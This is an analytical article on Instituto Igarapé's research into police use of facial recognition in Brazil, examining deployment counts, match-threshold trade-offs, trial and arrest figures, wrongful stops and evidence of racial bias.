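# Instituto Igarapé's research on facial recognition and surveillance technology in Brazil

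## The institute and the arrival of facial recognition in Brazil

Instituto Igarapé is an independent, non-profit think tank in Rio de Janeiro that studies public security and tries to influence policy on it. Between 2019 and 2022 it published studies on Brazilian public authorities' use of surveillance technology. Most dealt at least partly with facial recognition, software that turns an image of a face into measurements and compares them with stored ones. The researchers counted the systems that authorities had adopted, examined camera networks in three cities and compared the rules of other countries. When the research began, Brazilian police forces had only just started testing the technology on crowds, and the public knew of it mainly from scattered press reports and official announcements.

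### Founders, funders and researchers

Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, the institute's president, co-founded it with Robert Muggah. The World Economic Forum's profile *Ilona Szabó de Carvalho* lists earlier posts as executive secretary of the Global Commission on Drug Policy and of a national gun control campaign. Muggah, a political economist with an Oxford doctorate, also co-founded SecDev Group, a digital risk firm, according to the Forum's profile *Robert Muggah*.

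Instituto Igarapé's *Relatório Anual 2020*, which covers the year two of the main studies came out, lists the institute's fields as public, climate and digital security and their consequences for democracy. The institute's emphasis has since shifted. Its current statement of purpose, *About Igarapé*, names security, nature and climate, and mentions technology mainly as something that needs responsible use and regulation.

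The institute's list of supporters for 2020 includes Norway's foreign ministry, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the embassies of Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, the Open Society Foundations, Luminate, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Uber and Accenture, along with several Brazilian foundations and individual donors. The list gives no amounts and does not match funders to studies. Roughly nine-tenths of the institute's operating income that year, which was about R$6.3 million, was restricted money, nearly all of it for projects.

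The institute's separate list of partners includes Microsoft and Amazon, which have both sold facial recognition software, and the military and civil police of Rio de Janeiro state, whose capital was one of the three cities in the camera study. Such ties can give researchers access but can also make them more cautious in their criticism. Neither Oi nor Huawei, the companies behind Rio's first police pilot, appears among the supporters or partners.

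Three people did much of the institute's work on facial recognition. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher, presented its count of Brazilian projects at a privacy seminar in September 2019. She said there that the technology had acquired "silver bullet status" in public security, according to *Face recognition tech gains ground in Brazil* (Valente, 2019). Pedro Augusto Francisco, a senior researcher, wrote the comparison of national rules, *Regulação do reconhecimento facial no setor público* (Francisco, Hurel and Rielli, 2020), with Hurel and Mariana Rielli of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil. Muggah, then the institute's director of research, wrote about the technology with Francisco in the magazine *Americas Quarterly*. He had already worked with two colleagues on software that forecasts crime. *Future Crime* (Aguirre, Badran and Muggah, 2019) assessed what such tools promise and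 where they fall short.

### From a camera image to a police stop

In a police system, software searches ordinary video for faces, crops each one and corrects its size and tilt so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. It then converts each face into a list of numbers, usually called a template. Francisco and colleagues class these numbers as biometric data because they describe physical features particular to one person and make it possible to recognise that person. In early systems the numbers were measurements of the face, such as the distance between the eyes. In current systems a neural network produces them, and no single number means much on its own. Recognition depends on comparing whole lists, because two pictures of the same person usually produce lists that are closer together than those from pictures of different people.

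The police also keep a watchlist of stored faces, such as those of people wanted on arrest warrants. The software compares the passer-by's template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a preset threshold, an alert appears on a control-room screen, normally with the two pictures side by side. An operator looks at them and either discards the alert or passes it to officers in the street, who stop the person and check their documents.

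The first police pilot in Rio de Janeiro took place during the Carnival of 2019. According to *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024), a legal study of the technology, the military police ran 34 cameras in Copacabana for ten days with the telecommunications company Oi. Four officers, trained by Oi and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, coordinated the work. The software compared faces with records from the state's civil police, its traffic department and a database of missing and wanted people. The cameras captured 2,993,692 images of faces, and the software linked 2,465 of them (0.082 per cent) to a record. Operators were to discard false matches, in which the software wrongly identified someone as a person on the watchlist, as soon as they noticed them.

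If each of those links raised an alert, control room staff had about 250 a day to judge. One person can produce many images by walking past several cameras or lingering in front of one, so the number of images is not the number of people. The figure of 0.082 per cent does not measure accuracy, because it would be low if few wanted people went to Copacabana and also if the software missed most of those who did.

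The human check is the main safeguard in this chain, but it is weaker than it sounds. The software searches the whole watchlist for the faces most like the one in the street, so the false matches an operator sees tend to be lookalikes. The operator may also have poor pictures and little time. When the operator gets it wrong, police stop the wrong person, which has happened in Brazil. Comparing pictures also cannot reveal that the watchlist is out of date. If a court has cancelled a warrant and nobody has updated the list, the system can match the face correctly and officers can still be sent after somebody they have no reason to stop.

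### Authentication and identification

The same facial recognition software can be used for authentication or identification. Authentication is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be. Identification is a one-to-many search that compares a face with a list of people to find out who it is. Instituto Igarapé's *Metodologia para analisar a implementação de tecnologias de vigilância pelo Estado* (2022) includes both in its definition, as ordinary usage does. A bus company that checks the holder of a free pass and a police force that scans a carnival crowd are both "using facial recognition", though little that is true of the bus company's system is true of the police force's.

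Authentication and street surveillance differ most in accuracy. A person who wants to pass an authentication check stands still and faces the camera, often in decent light, and the software compares the result with one picture, whereas people in a street don't pose. Pereira (2025), in *Dispersão da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no âmbito da segurança pública brasileira*, mentions the angle of the face and the lighting as sources of error. The institute's typology draws a similar contrast between images framed on the face, such as a driving licence photograph, and faces extracted from general footage of stadiums or shopping centres.

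Even with perfect pictures the search would be harder, for a reason that is plain arithmetic. Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. In authentication an impostor then has one chance in a million of getting through. In identification every passer-by goes up against the whole watchlist. If *p* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and *N* is the number of faces on the list, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off at least one false match is

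1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *p* when that product is small.

(The formula assumes the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true of real faces, but it gives the right order of magnitude.) With 10,000 faces on the list, a one-in-a-million chance of a false match becomes about one in a hundred. A vendor's accuracy figure for one-to-one comparison is therefore a poor guide to how well the same product will work in a square full of people.

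The two uses also need different data. To authenticate someone, an authority needs one stored picture of that person, who has usually provided it for that purpose. Serpro, the federal data processing company, confirms the identity of driving licence holders this way. To identify people, the police need a watchlist, which they have to build from several databases and keep current, and they have to scan everyone who walks by to find the few who are on it. Nearly all the faces that the Copacabana cameras captured led to no record.

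People generally know when a machine is authenticating them, because they have to present themselves to it, but they may not know when one is identifying them in a crowd. The institute's typology covers this: it lists the individual as a source of surveillance data and includes in that category faces that authorities collect without consent.

People who know that a system uses facial recognition have not necessarily agreed to it, though, and pictures collected for one use can later be put to the other. Valente reports that the early bus systems required passengers to accept facial recognition in order to travel. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* describes one fare scheme in which the operator could share the data with the security forces "when requested". A photograph that a passenger gave to prove a right to free travel might then be used in a police search.

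### What the threshold does

No threshold setting eliminates both false matches and missed matches, in which a wanted person walks past without triggering an alert. If the police lower the threshold, the software accepts weaker resemblances, so it finds more of the wanted people who pass, including those the camera captured poorly, but it also produces more false matches. If they raise it, false matches fall and missed matches rise. Better software or cameras can reduce both errors at once.

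A hypothetical example shows how severe the trade-off can be. Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras in a day, 20 of them are wanted, and the watchlist holds 10,000 faces.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false match in one comparison | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| False alerts in the day | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Wanted people found | 18 | 12 |
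| Wanted people missed | 2 | 8 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | under 2% | about 55% |

At the lower setting, the police find six more wanted people but get about 990 more false alerts. The main problem is that wanted people are rare in a crowd. Even an excellent detection rate applies to only 20 people, while an error rate that looks tiny applies to 99,980. Doubling the watchlist roughly doubles the false alerts, even if none of the added people are near the cameras.

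Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many innocent people the police may stop for each fugitive they catch. Errors matter less for a bus company, where a threshold that is too low lets a few people ride on someone else's pass and one that is too high rejects some legitimate passholders. In policing, a person who is falsely matched may face armed officers. A police force's arrest count means little without the threshold, the size of the watchlist, the number of alerts and the number that officers found to be wrong.

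### From bus fares to carnival crowds

Brazilian politicians were discussing facial recognition well before the police took it up. In 2004 Eduardo Paes, then a federal deputy and later mayor of Rio, proposed a bill on using facial biometrics to authenticate access to tax data. Practical use began around 2011 on buses, where operators wanted to stop people from using passes that belonged to passengers entitled to free travel. Instituto Igarapé's *Implementação de tecnologias de vigilância no Brasil e na América Latina* (2022) describes the early pilots as mainly in transport, with public security becoming prominent only from 2018. From 2012 to 2014, authorities tried out other monitoring tools around the large events Brazil was hosting.

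The security pilots of 2018 and 2019 moved the technology from authentication to identification. Police in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba all had systems running in 2019. Several trials took place at festivals, including the one in Copacabana, a four-day carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, and the São João festival in Campina Grande, Paraíba. Festivals suit a pilot because they bring a dense crowd into a known area for a few days, but they are also about the hardest place to get a clear picture of a face. In Rio, the police followed the Carnival trial with a two-month second phase that brought the number of cameras to 95. Brasil de Fato lists the Maracanã stadium and Santos Dumont airport among the project's sites that year.

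Politics strongly influenced the timing. Wilson Witzel, who became governor of Rio in 2019, had campaigned on installing thousands of facial recognition cameras across the city, and travelled to Israel in 2018 to look at the technology. Pereira links the expansion to the rise of a far right that put public security at the centre of its programme.

On 24 October 2019, the justice minister, Sérgio Moro, signed Ordinance 793, which made federal money available for facial recognition. The ordinance set out financial incentives for carrying out national security policy and listed facial recognition under fighting violent crime. Article 4 made video monitoring of public places eligible for money from the National Public Security Fund if the system included facial recognition, automatic reading of text such as number plates, or artificial intelligence. The fund exceeded R$1 billion in 2021 and came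 close to R$2 billion in 2022, though only part of that could have gone on cameras. The ordinance did not require anyone to buy the technology, and it set no conditions on transparency or accountability. At the time, Brazil had no specific law on facial recognition, and the LGPD, the general data protection law of 2018, largely exempted public security.

It is harder to say how much the ordinance changed. Pereira treats it as the start of the technology's wide spread, while *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a national survey by the research centre CESeC and the federal public defender's office (DPU), describes it as consolidating a use that had been growing since 2014. The second reading fits the dates better, because the pilots in Rio, Bahia and Paraíba all came before October 2019. The fund was also not the only source of public money. Pereira describes how budget amendments by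 Delegado Waldir, a politician from Goiás, helped bring facial recognition cameras to Bonópolis, a town of 4,500 people where fewer than two in five homes have basic sanitation.

### The institute's publications on the subject

- 2019: *Reconhecimento facial no Brasil*, an infographic of publicly reported projects since 2011 (the institute's later survey dates it 2020).
- July 2019: *Future Crime*, a strategic note on crime prediction software.
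- 2020: *Mais câmeras, mais segurança?* ("More cameras, more security?"), a study of camera systems in Salvador, Campinas and Rio de Janeiro.
- June 2020: *Regulação do reconhecimento facial no setor público*, a comparison of foreign rules and Brazilian bills, with Data Privacy Brasil.
- August 2022: *Metodologia para analisar a implementação de tecnologias de vigilância pelo Estado*, a typology for classifying state surveillance.
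- November 2022: *Implementação de tecnologias de vigilância no Brasil e na América Latina*, a survey that applies the typology to Brazil and 13 other countries.

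## Counting the deployments

In September 2019, Hurel presented Instituto Igarapé's first count of facial recognition projects in Brazil. It included 37 publicly reported projects since 2011, 19 of them from 2018 or 2019. According to Valente, 21 were in transport and 13 in public security. Some of the other three were probably in border control, which Valente also mentions.

The English version of Valente's article mistakenly gives the total as "37 countries" in Brazil, under a subheading about 37 cities. The Portuguese text, in Informe Manaus' *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial são usadas em 37 cidades no país*, gives it as 37 "iniciativas em cidades" (initiatives in cities). One city can have several initiatives, so the count does not show how many cities used the technology.

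The split by use is more informative than the total. The typical transport project checked fares on buses, so more than half of the projects counted probably had little to do with street surveillance. The 13 security projects included building access control as well as cameras, so the number that searched crowds for wanted people may have been well below 13.

### Three totals for the same count

In June 2020, Francisco and colleagues counted at least 48 publicly reported cases of public authorities adopting facial recognition up to May 2019. Later press coverage put the total at 47. New projects cannot explain the rise from 37 to 48, because the count of 48 stops four months before Hurel's presentation. The counts of 37 and 48 both include 13 public security projects, so the difference is entirely in other uses, which account for 24 cases in the smaller count and 35 in the larger.

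The researchers may have found more of the old bus schemes after the seminar, or the presentation may have covered only city projects, as the Portuguese wording suggests, and left out state and federal ones. Neither Valente nor Francisco and colleagues explain the gap. The figure of 47 is also unexplained, though it could be a slip for 48. Instituto Igarapé later described the work as a 2018 study, although the count runs into 2019.

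The discrepancy does not matter for public security deployments, but 48 is the better number for facial recognition as a whole because Francisco and colleagues state what they counted and when the count ended.

### From one technology to fourteen

Instituto Igarapé then widened its research from facial recognition to state surveillance in general. In August 2022 it published a typology, a set of categories for sorting cases. Each case is one publicly reported project in which a public authority adopts a technology. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, collected cases, and then revised the categories to fit them.

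The researchers assigned each case to one of seven sectors and one or more of 14 functionalities, such as facial recognition, number plate reading, video monitoring, drones, spyware and "monitoring of flows of people and objects". The typology also has categories for the source and type of data, the developer and the body that runs the system, but not for whether the system is still running.

The researchers let the functionalities overlap to capture a technology's social purpose as well as its technical workings. A street camera that recognises faces can count as video monitoring, facial recognition and monitoring of flows. This gives a fuller description of each project but makes percentages hard to interpret.

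The team gathered its cases in 2020 and 2021, starting with reports, academic work and the national and local press. For Brazil, it also searched the websites of the federal and state audit courts, the federal and state transparency portals, and the states' purchasing sites. Those records could confirm what an authority had bought and supply details missing from news stories. For the 13 other Latin American countries, the team relied on secondary sources, mostly the press.

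The survey that followed in November 2022 covers 300 cases:

| Sector | Brazil | 13 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Public security | 181 | 34 |
| Health | 35 | 20 |
| Events and tourism | 7 | 0 |
| Intelligence | 6 | 2 |
| Economy | 5 | 4 |
| Transport | 2 | 0 |
| Education | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 237 | 63 |

Public security accounts for 76.4 per cent of the Brazilian cases and 54 per cent of those in the 13 other countries. Brazil has more recorded cases than the other countries combined, but this is weak evidence of how much surveillance each country has. Instituto Igarapé attributes the lower count elsewhere to more limited sources.

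Hurel's count had 21 transport projects that used facial recognition alone, but the much broader survey has only two transport cases in Brazil, or 12 with the ten public security cases that overlap with transport. Most of the fare schemes must have dropped out or moved to another category, and the institute does not explain which. The survey therefore does not simply add to the first count, and public security's large share depends partly on what the researchers included.

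### 8.7 per cent of what?

In the survey's text, facial recognition accounts for 8.7 per cent of "cases" in Brazilian public security. That would be about 16 of the 181 security cases, or about 21 if the base were all 237 Brazilian cases. Neither total can be right, because a note to the same passage gives 161 security cases that monitored flows of people and objects, and 21.12 per cent of those alone, or 34 cases, used facial recognition.

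Another note supplies the missing denominator. The researchers assigned 424 functionalities to the 181 security cases, and the 161 instances of flow monitoring are 38 per cent of 424, exactly the share that the survey gives for them. Applied to facial recognition, the same base gives

0.087 × 424 ≈ 37 cases, and 37 ÷ 181 ≈ 20 per cent.

About one security case in five used facial recognition, assuming no case received the label twice. The data categories offer a separate check. Biometric data made up 14.1 per cent of the 255 classifications in public security, or 36, which is almost the same as the number of facial recognition labels.

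The correction also changes the comparison with the rest of the region, where 12.3 per cent of 81 functionalities is 10, or 29 per cent of the 34 security cases. Even the original percentages were not quite comparable, because the researchers left apps, drones and body cameras out of the regional search, which gives each remaining label a larger share.

The count of 37 may be too low. According to the institute, a case generally received three to five functionalities, but 424 functionalities across 181 cases is an average of only 2.3. Many cases must have had just one or two, perhaps because the source was a short news item or a bare purchasing record, which could easily mention cameras and omit the software behind them.

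The figure also covers only public security. The survey lists a customs system at 14 international airports under "economy", though the system looks for passengers with a record of suspicious activity, which is a form of identification. It also lists, under "health", cameras at a São Paulo metro station that used facial recognition to check masks and temperatures during the pandemic.

### What shapes the count

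A third of the Brazilian cases, 79 of 237, date from 2020. The pandemic is an obvious cause, though at least 44 of the 79 came from sectors other than health. Instituto Igarapé attributes the peak to both new deployments and heavier press coverage of surveillance, and warns that any peak in its data may reflect more reporting. The timing of the search may also have contributed, since the team collected cases in 2020 and 2021, when stories from those years were easiest to find, and complained that government portals kept failing or changing their addresses. Dates from signed contracts would help separate a rise in adoption from a rise in coverage, but the survey does not provide them for each case.

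Uneven access to data also affects the map. The five states with the most security cases are Santa Catarina, Minas Gerais, São Paulo, Rio Grande do Sul and Rio de Janeiro. In a note, the researchers say they had better access to data from these states, and they list the portals that supplied it. A state that publishes its tenders will rank above one that hides them, even if both buy the same equipment. Secrecy also distorts comparisons between sectors. The survey has only six Brazilian intelligence cases, and the institute suggests a lack of transparency as the reason.

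The number of cases also doesn't show how large each system is. A police monitoring centre with 216 cameras in Erechim, Rio Grande do Sul, counts as one case, and so does the far larger system in Bahia, which the institute presents as a symbol of how quickly the technology spread. The Bahia system began in Salvador, the state capital, at the Carnival of 2019. According to the institute, it reached 77 municipalities in 2021, at a cost of about R$665 million for 4,095 new cameras that could recognise wanted people, weapons and number plates. That is roughly R$162,000 per camera, so the money presumably paid for much more than the cameras.

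The institute's source for the 77 municipalities, a state government announcement of July 2021, was less definite. Its headline read that Salvador and 77 more municipalities *contarão com* ("will have") the expanded service, so the figure describes a plan, and the total including Salvador would be 78. A researcher in Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades* puts the number of Bahian municipalities that have adopted facial recognition at more than 60. The expansion clearly happened, though it may have fallen short of the announcement.

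The counts also do not measure use. A system that scans a crowd every day and one that the police switched off after a month would each count as one deployment. Operating hours would show the difference, but authorities seldom publish them. In Erechim, the institute found little public information even on whether the cameras worked well or received maintenance.

### O Panóptico's running total

The research centre CESeC has followed facial recognition in Brazilian public security since 2019 through its project O Panóptico, and it separately records arrests and errors. The project's *Metodologia de monitoramento* sets narrower rules than Instituto Igarapé's. A project enters the database when a public body starts to test facial recognition, buys it or accepts it as a gift. Private bodies count if they share data for public security. The database covers streets, stadiums and schools, concentrates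 on identification, and leaves out private premises such as shops and banks.

The researchers use a broader range of sources, including news, transparency portals, official gazettes, social media, tips from the public and freedom of information requests, which can uncover a project that no newspaper has mentioned. They also follow each project over time and give it one of eight statuses, from planning to closure.

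"Active" projects include systems in regular use, in occasional use, under test, and still out to tender, which have not yet scanned anybody. O Panóptico has a stricter category, *atuantes* ("operating"), for systems already monitoring people, but the totals usually cited are for active projects.

Most of those totals were reported second-hand. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* gives the total for 2023, and Pereira gives regional figures for 2024 that add up to 306. The total for April 2025 is in O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, gave a higher total that September (in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*). The newest total, from July 2026, comes from *The Economist*, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why crime will decline in (most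 of) Brazil*.

| Date | Projects | People covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | at least 195 | not given | Rápido no Ar |
| 2024 | 306 active | not given | Pereira |
| April 2025 | 376 active | almost 83 million | O Jacaré |
| September 2025 | 442 | 87 million | Nunes |
| July 2026 | 560 active | about 99 million | Marginal Revolution |

Slides on the 2025 national survey by CESeC and DPU give figures of 337 active projects and 81 million people, while O Jacaré's coverage of the same survey gives higher figures. An earlier cut-off date for the slides could explain the difference, but neither source states its cut-off date.

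The number of people covered needs more caution than the number of projects. O Panóptico adds up the whole populations, from the 2022 census, of all municipalities where a system is in use or under test in public places, counting each municipality once. The total therefore includes São Paulo residents who never pass a camera and excludes commuters from towns without cameras. It shows how many people live under an authority that uses the technology, but is much too high as an estimate of how many faces the software scans on a given day. CESeC's own wording, "potentially watched", is fair, but retellings tend to drop "potentially". *The Economist*, for example, has the projects "gaze upon" 99 million people.

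Between April 2025 and July 2026, the number of active projects rose by 49 per cent, but the number of people covered rose by only 19 per cent. Much of the growth was probably in small towns and in cities that already had a project, since new projects there add few or no people to the population covered. Schools may also account for some of it, because the latest total includes schools that use facial recognition to take attendance, not to look for fugitives.

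The number of projects also depends on how authorities divide their purchases. In 2023 Goiás, with many small municipal schemes, had 45 of the 195 projects, while the far more populous state of São Paulo had 12. The city of São Paulo has since built a network of about 50,000 cameras, which would count as a single project. Spending figures are also uncertain. O Jacaré puts the total national investment in April 2025 at R$160 million or more, less than a quarter of what Bahia alone had announced in 2021. The national figure may include only projects with a published price, and the Bahian figure covers more than facial recognition.

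### Why the two series do not join

The institute's 48 cases in 2019 are not directly comparable with O Panóptico's 195 projects in 2023. Thirty-five of the 48 were not mainly for public security, which puts them outside O Panóptico's scope. The institute's count is also cumulative, covering every case publicly reported since 2011, whereas O Panóptico's count of active projects excludes finished ones and includes tenders.

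Counting only public security projects gives a neater sequence of 13 in 2019, about 37 by the end of 2021 and 195 in 2023, but the search method changed at each step. The institute first counted publicly reported projects, then added procurement portals, and O Panóptico added gazettes and freedom of information requests. Each change would have raised the total even if no authority had bought anything new. O Panóptico also counts stadiums and schools, which the institute could place under events or education.

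O Panóptico's series is better evidence of growth because one team maintains it under one set of rules. The reports of 195 and 442 projects do not specify that all were active, but the counts of 306 in 2024, 376 in April 2025 and 560 in July 2026 all refer to active projects. A few reclassified tenders could not explain a rise that large.

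## Evidence on wrongful identification, racial bias and crime

*Mais câmeras, mais segurança?* (2020) was Instituto Igarapé's main study of how cameras affect public security. The institute describes it as an analysis of the effects of video monitoring in Salvador, Campinas and Rio de Janeiro. Video monitoring covers much more than facial recognition, so even a clear effect on crime would not have shown how much the face-matching software contributed. The institute's annual report gives no crime result for any of the three cities.

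The press account in Rápido no Ar focuses on wrongful identification. According to that account, the study warned that the software can make errors when developers build it on a set of faces that lacks diversity. The reasoning is that a network trained on few Black faces learns less about what distinguishes one from another, and may give two different people similar templates. The warning, as reported, does not include a measurement of how often such errors occurred in the three cities.

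### The 34.7 per cent figure

In *Brazil's Risky Bet on Tech to Fight Crime*, a 2020 Americas Quarterly essay, Muggah and Francisco (credited there as Pereira) cited the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini for facial recognition error rates of 34.7 per cent for Black women and 0.8 per cent for white men. They argued that the technology could go badly wrong in a country where 64 per cent of prisoners are Black.

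The figures come from a 2018 test by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, of software that classifies faces as male or female. The software did not compare one face with another and had no watchlist, so it could not produce a false match. The 34.7 per cent is the share of darker-skinned women whom one product labelled as men, the highest rate of any product tested.

The test is still relevant because it showed that commercial face software can work far worse for one group than for another, but it can't be used to estimate how many innocent Black women a police camera will flag. The US standards institute NIST, which has tested identification directly, found in 2019 that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black people, though the gap varied widely between products and was undetectable in some identification software. How often a Brazilian city's cameras wrongly flag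 Black people therefore depends partly on which product its police bought.

Rio's military police use FindFace, from the Russian company NTechLab. Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Reconhecimento Facial*, report that the company ranked first in NIST's 2021 test on police photographs and nineteenth in 2025, out of roughly 400 companies. These are high rankings, but people pose for police photographs and not for surveillance cameras, and a ranking on overall accuracy does not show whether the software misidentifies some groups more often than others.

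### From faces to arrests

The Brazilian facial recognition trial that critics cite most often took place at Feira de Santana's 2019 carnival. Brasil de Fato reports more than 1.3 million faces scanned, 903 alerts, 18 warrants served and 15 arrests.

- 903 ÷ 1,300,000 ≈ 0.07 per cent, or one alert for about every 1,440 faces.
- 18 ÷ 903 ≈ 2.0 per cent of alerts for each warrant served.
- 15 ÷ 903 ≈ 1.7 per cent of alerts for each arrest.

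*Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* puts the trial's efficacy at under 4 per cent, and the AI Incident Database puts it at 3.6 per cent. Those figures fit only if the warrants and arrests are added together ((18 + 15) ÷ 903 ≈ 3.7 per cent), which would be right if the 15 arrests were unrelated to the 18 warrants. If police arrested 15 people on those 18 warrants, which seems at least as likely, the better figure is about 2 per cent.

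An alert can come to nothing because the operator discards it, the person has gone by the time officers arrive, or it repeats an earlier alert for the same person. The Feira counts do not separate these outcomes, so the other 96 or 98 per cent of alerts should not all be counted as false matches.

For the Salvador Carnival a few weeks earlier, Bahia's public security department reported 152 "positive alerts", 32 people stopped and taken in, and one arrest, of a man wanted for homicide who had dressed as a woman for the festival (SSP-BA, 2019). The department presented this as a success, but by its own figures police took in 31 people whom they did not arrest.

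By far the most detailed figures come from the police themselves. Ferreira and colleagues are four officers of Rio's military police, and they followed every alert in the centre of the city during 2024:

| Outcome of the alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officers did not find the person | 753 | 57.3% |
| Arrest on a warrant | 248 | 18.9% |
| Stopped, but no warrant in force | 139 | 10.6% |
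| Stopped, but the wrong person | 106 | 8.1% |
| System error or missing image | 58 | 4.4% |
| Stopped, then released under election rules | 8 | 0.6% |
| Total | 1,312 | |

Of the 501 people officers stopped, 248 went to jail, while officers could not confirm a warrant against 245. The software misidentified 106 of those stopped, and the human check did not catch the errors. This happened even though the system used a similarity threshold of 77 per cent, which the manufacturer considers very high.

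The larger group of mistaken stops (139, against 106 in the other) apparently came from errors in the watchlist rather than false matches. Daily updates from the courts might have prevented most of those 139 stops, but better cameras and fairer training data would not have prevented any.

The true number of false matches is probably higher than 106. The officers' study calls the 753 people nobody found "fugitives", but no one checked their documents. If the software was wrong about them as often as it was about the people officers stopped (21 per cent), about 160 of them were also false matches.

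Ferreira and colleagues argue that a false match does little harm, since officers release the person at once and no violation of rights remains. Rio's public defenders object to wrongful stops, the secrecy around the database and the reinforcement of existing biases. The argument that false matches do little harm is strongest when the stop is a short, polite document check, which is not always the case.

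### The errors that become public

CESeC documented 24 failures of facial recognition in Brazil between 2019 and April 2025, according to O Jacaré. This count falls far short of the total because CESeC has to rely on victims who complain and journalists who report their cases. One police area in Rio recorded more than four times as many false matches in a single year as CESeC found nationwide in more than six years.

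In one case that became public, police in Aracaju wrongly stopped João Antônio Bastos, a personal trainer, in 2024. The AI Incident Database has a fuller account of the case of Davi, a young Black man in Salvador. A camera at the Lapa station matched his face with that of a wanted man in the security department's database. The system then tracked him through 15 stations, along a 22-kilometre route to Mussurunga, where police stopped him. Officers compared him with the wanted man only after stopping him, saw that he was someone else and let him go.

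Davi's case shows that following someone for longer does not correct a false match. Once the system has identified the wrong man, more pictures of him, even from fifteen stations, only confirm that it is still following the same person.

In April 2024 a man named Natan reported that police had stopped him in Rio because of a facial recognition failure. The military police said they had found no record of an alert in the Bonsucesso district that day. Brasil de Fato notes that the local battalion had publicised three successful uses of the cameras on social media that year, while the force publishes nothing comparable about errors. Without a public log of alerts, an outsider cannot tell whether the software failed, the record went missing or officers stopped Natan for some other reason.

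### Three claims about race

The best-known Brazilian figure on race comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a research network with close ties to CESeC. Its study *Retratos da Violência* found 151 arrests with facial recognition in four states in 2019. Brasil de Fato reports that the arrests took place from June to October, with 51.7 per cent in Bahia, 37.1 per cent in Rio, 7.3 per cent in Santa Catarina and 3.3 per cent in Paraíba. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil*, which starts the period in March, adds that the researchers knew the race of 42 of those arrested, and that 38 of them (90.5 per cent) were Black. The other four were white.

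The 42 were the people for whom information on race existed, and nobody knows the race of the other 109. In principle, the Black share among all 151 could be anywhere from 25 to 97 per cent. If the 42 had been a random sample, the range would probably be 78 to 96 per cent. Rápido no Ar reports a later CESeC total of 184 arrests in 2019, again with more than 90 per cent Black, but doesn't say how many had a recorded race.

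People use this figure to support three different claims: that the software makes more mistakes on Black faces, that police use it more against Black people, and that the watchlist is already unequal before the software is used. All three may be true, but they need different evidence.

Arrest figures are almost no help in measuring mistakes, because when police arrest someone on a valid warrant, the software most likely matched the face correctly. Measuring racial bias in the software would require dividing the number of false matches in each racial group by the number of people in that group who walked past the cameras. The 24 failures CESeC recorded are too few and too dependent on publicity to provide the number of false matches, and the Rio outcomes are not broken down by race. Neither source has the number of people in each group who passed the cameras. The evidence for the claim of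 racial bias comes from laboratory tests abroad, chiefly NIST's.

The figure of 38 out of 42 arrests, or 90 per cent, is more direct evidence of how police use the technology, but it should be compared with the population where the arrests took place. More than half of the 151 arrests were in Bahia, where about four in five residents are Black by the census definition, which combines *preto* and *pardo*. Ninety per cent is still high compared with Bahia's population, but the gap is much smaller than it is for Brazil as a whole.

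Brasil de Fato describes most of those arrested in 2019 as small-time drug dealers. Nunes told Rápido no Ar that those arrested were mainly young Black men accused of non-violent crimes, especially drug offences. Police and governments decide which warrants to load and where to install the cameras, so they could limit the search to violent crime.

The closest available evidence on the racial makeup of the watchlist is the prison population. Muggah and Francisco put the Black share of prisoners at 64 per cent, and *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* gives 66.7 per cent for 2019, compared with a little over half of the country's population. The watchlist covers fugitives rather than prisoners, but the same police and courts produce both groups. If the watchlist has a similar racial makeup, even software that made no mistakes would disproportionately send officers after Black people.

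Horrara Moreira, who coordinates a campaign to ban police use of the technology, similarly argues in Expresso Carioca that cutting errors almost to zero would leave the racism in place, because software given more data about Black people may indicate that they commit more crimes. That objection fits crime prediction better than face matching, which compares pictures and does not estimate anyone's conduct. A simpler reason for the same conclusion is who is on the watchlist.

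An unequal watchlist can also produce unequal errors, because false matches usually occur between people who look alike, who are usually of the same race. If a watchlist contains 6,700 Black and 3,300 white faces, and false matches occur only within each group, at a rate of one in a million comparisons, a Black passer-by has a 0.67 per cent chance of setting off a false match and a white passer-by 0.33 per cent. The Black passer-by runs twice the risk even though the software is equally accurate for both groups. Training the software on a more diverse set of faces, the remedy that the institute's 2020 warning implies, would not change this disparity.

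### What the police can show

The case for the technology rests on the number of fugitives caught, which has become large. Bahia's cameras led police to 1,131 wanted people in 2024 and to 2,397 arrests since 2019, according to Jornal do Sudoeste's *Reconhecimento Facial alcança 12 foragidos nas primeiras 48h de 2025* (2025). Nearly half of the arrests in those six years came in 2024. CESeC had found 509 arrests nationwide from 2019 to 2022, though Nunes said at the time that the real number was much higher.

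São Paulo's Smart Sampa is the largest city programme. The contract of August 2023 provided for 20,000 cameras at R$9.8 million a month, or about R$118 million a year. The authorities now credit the system with more than 3,000 arrests of fugitives and say it has helped them catch nearly 6,000 people committing a crime. Only the fugitive arrests are clearly a result of facial recognition, because an operator watching ordinary video can also spot a crime in progress.

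Ferreira and colleagues make the boldest claim for efficiency, concluding that facial recognition is 309 times as effective as stops by Segurança Presente, a programme of extra street patrols in central Rio. One in two stops after a facial recognition alert there ended in an arrest. Segurança Presente officers stopped 53,218 people in 2024 and made 86 such arrests, or one for every 618 stops.

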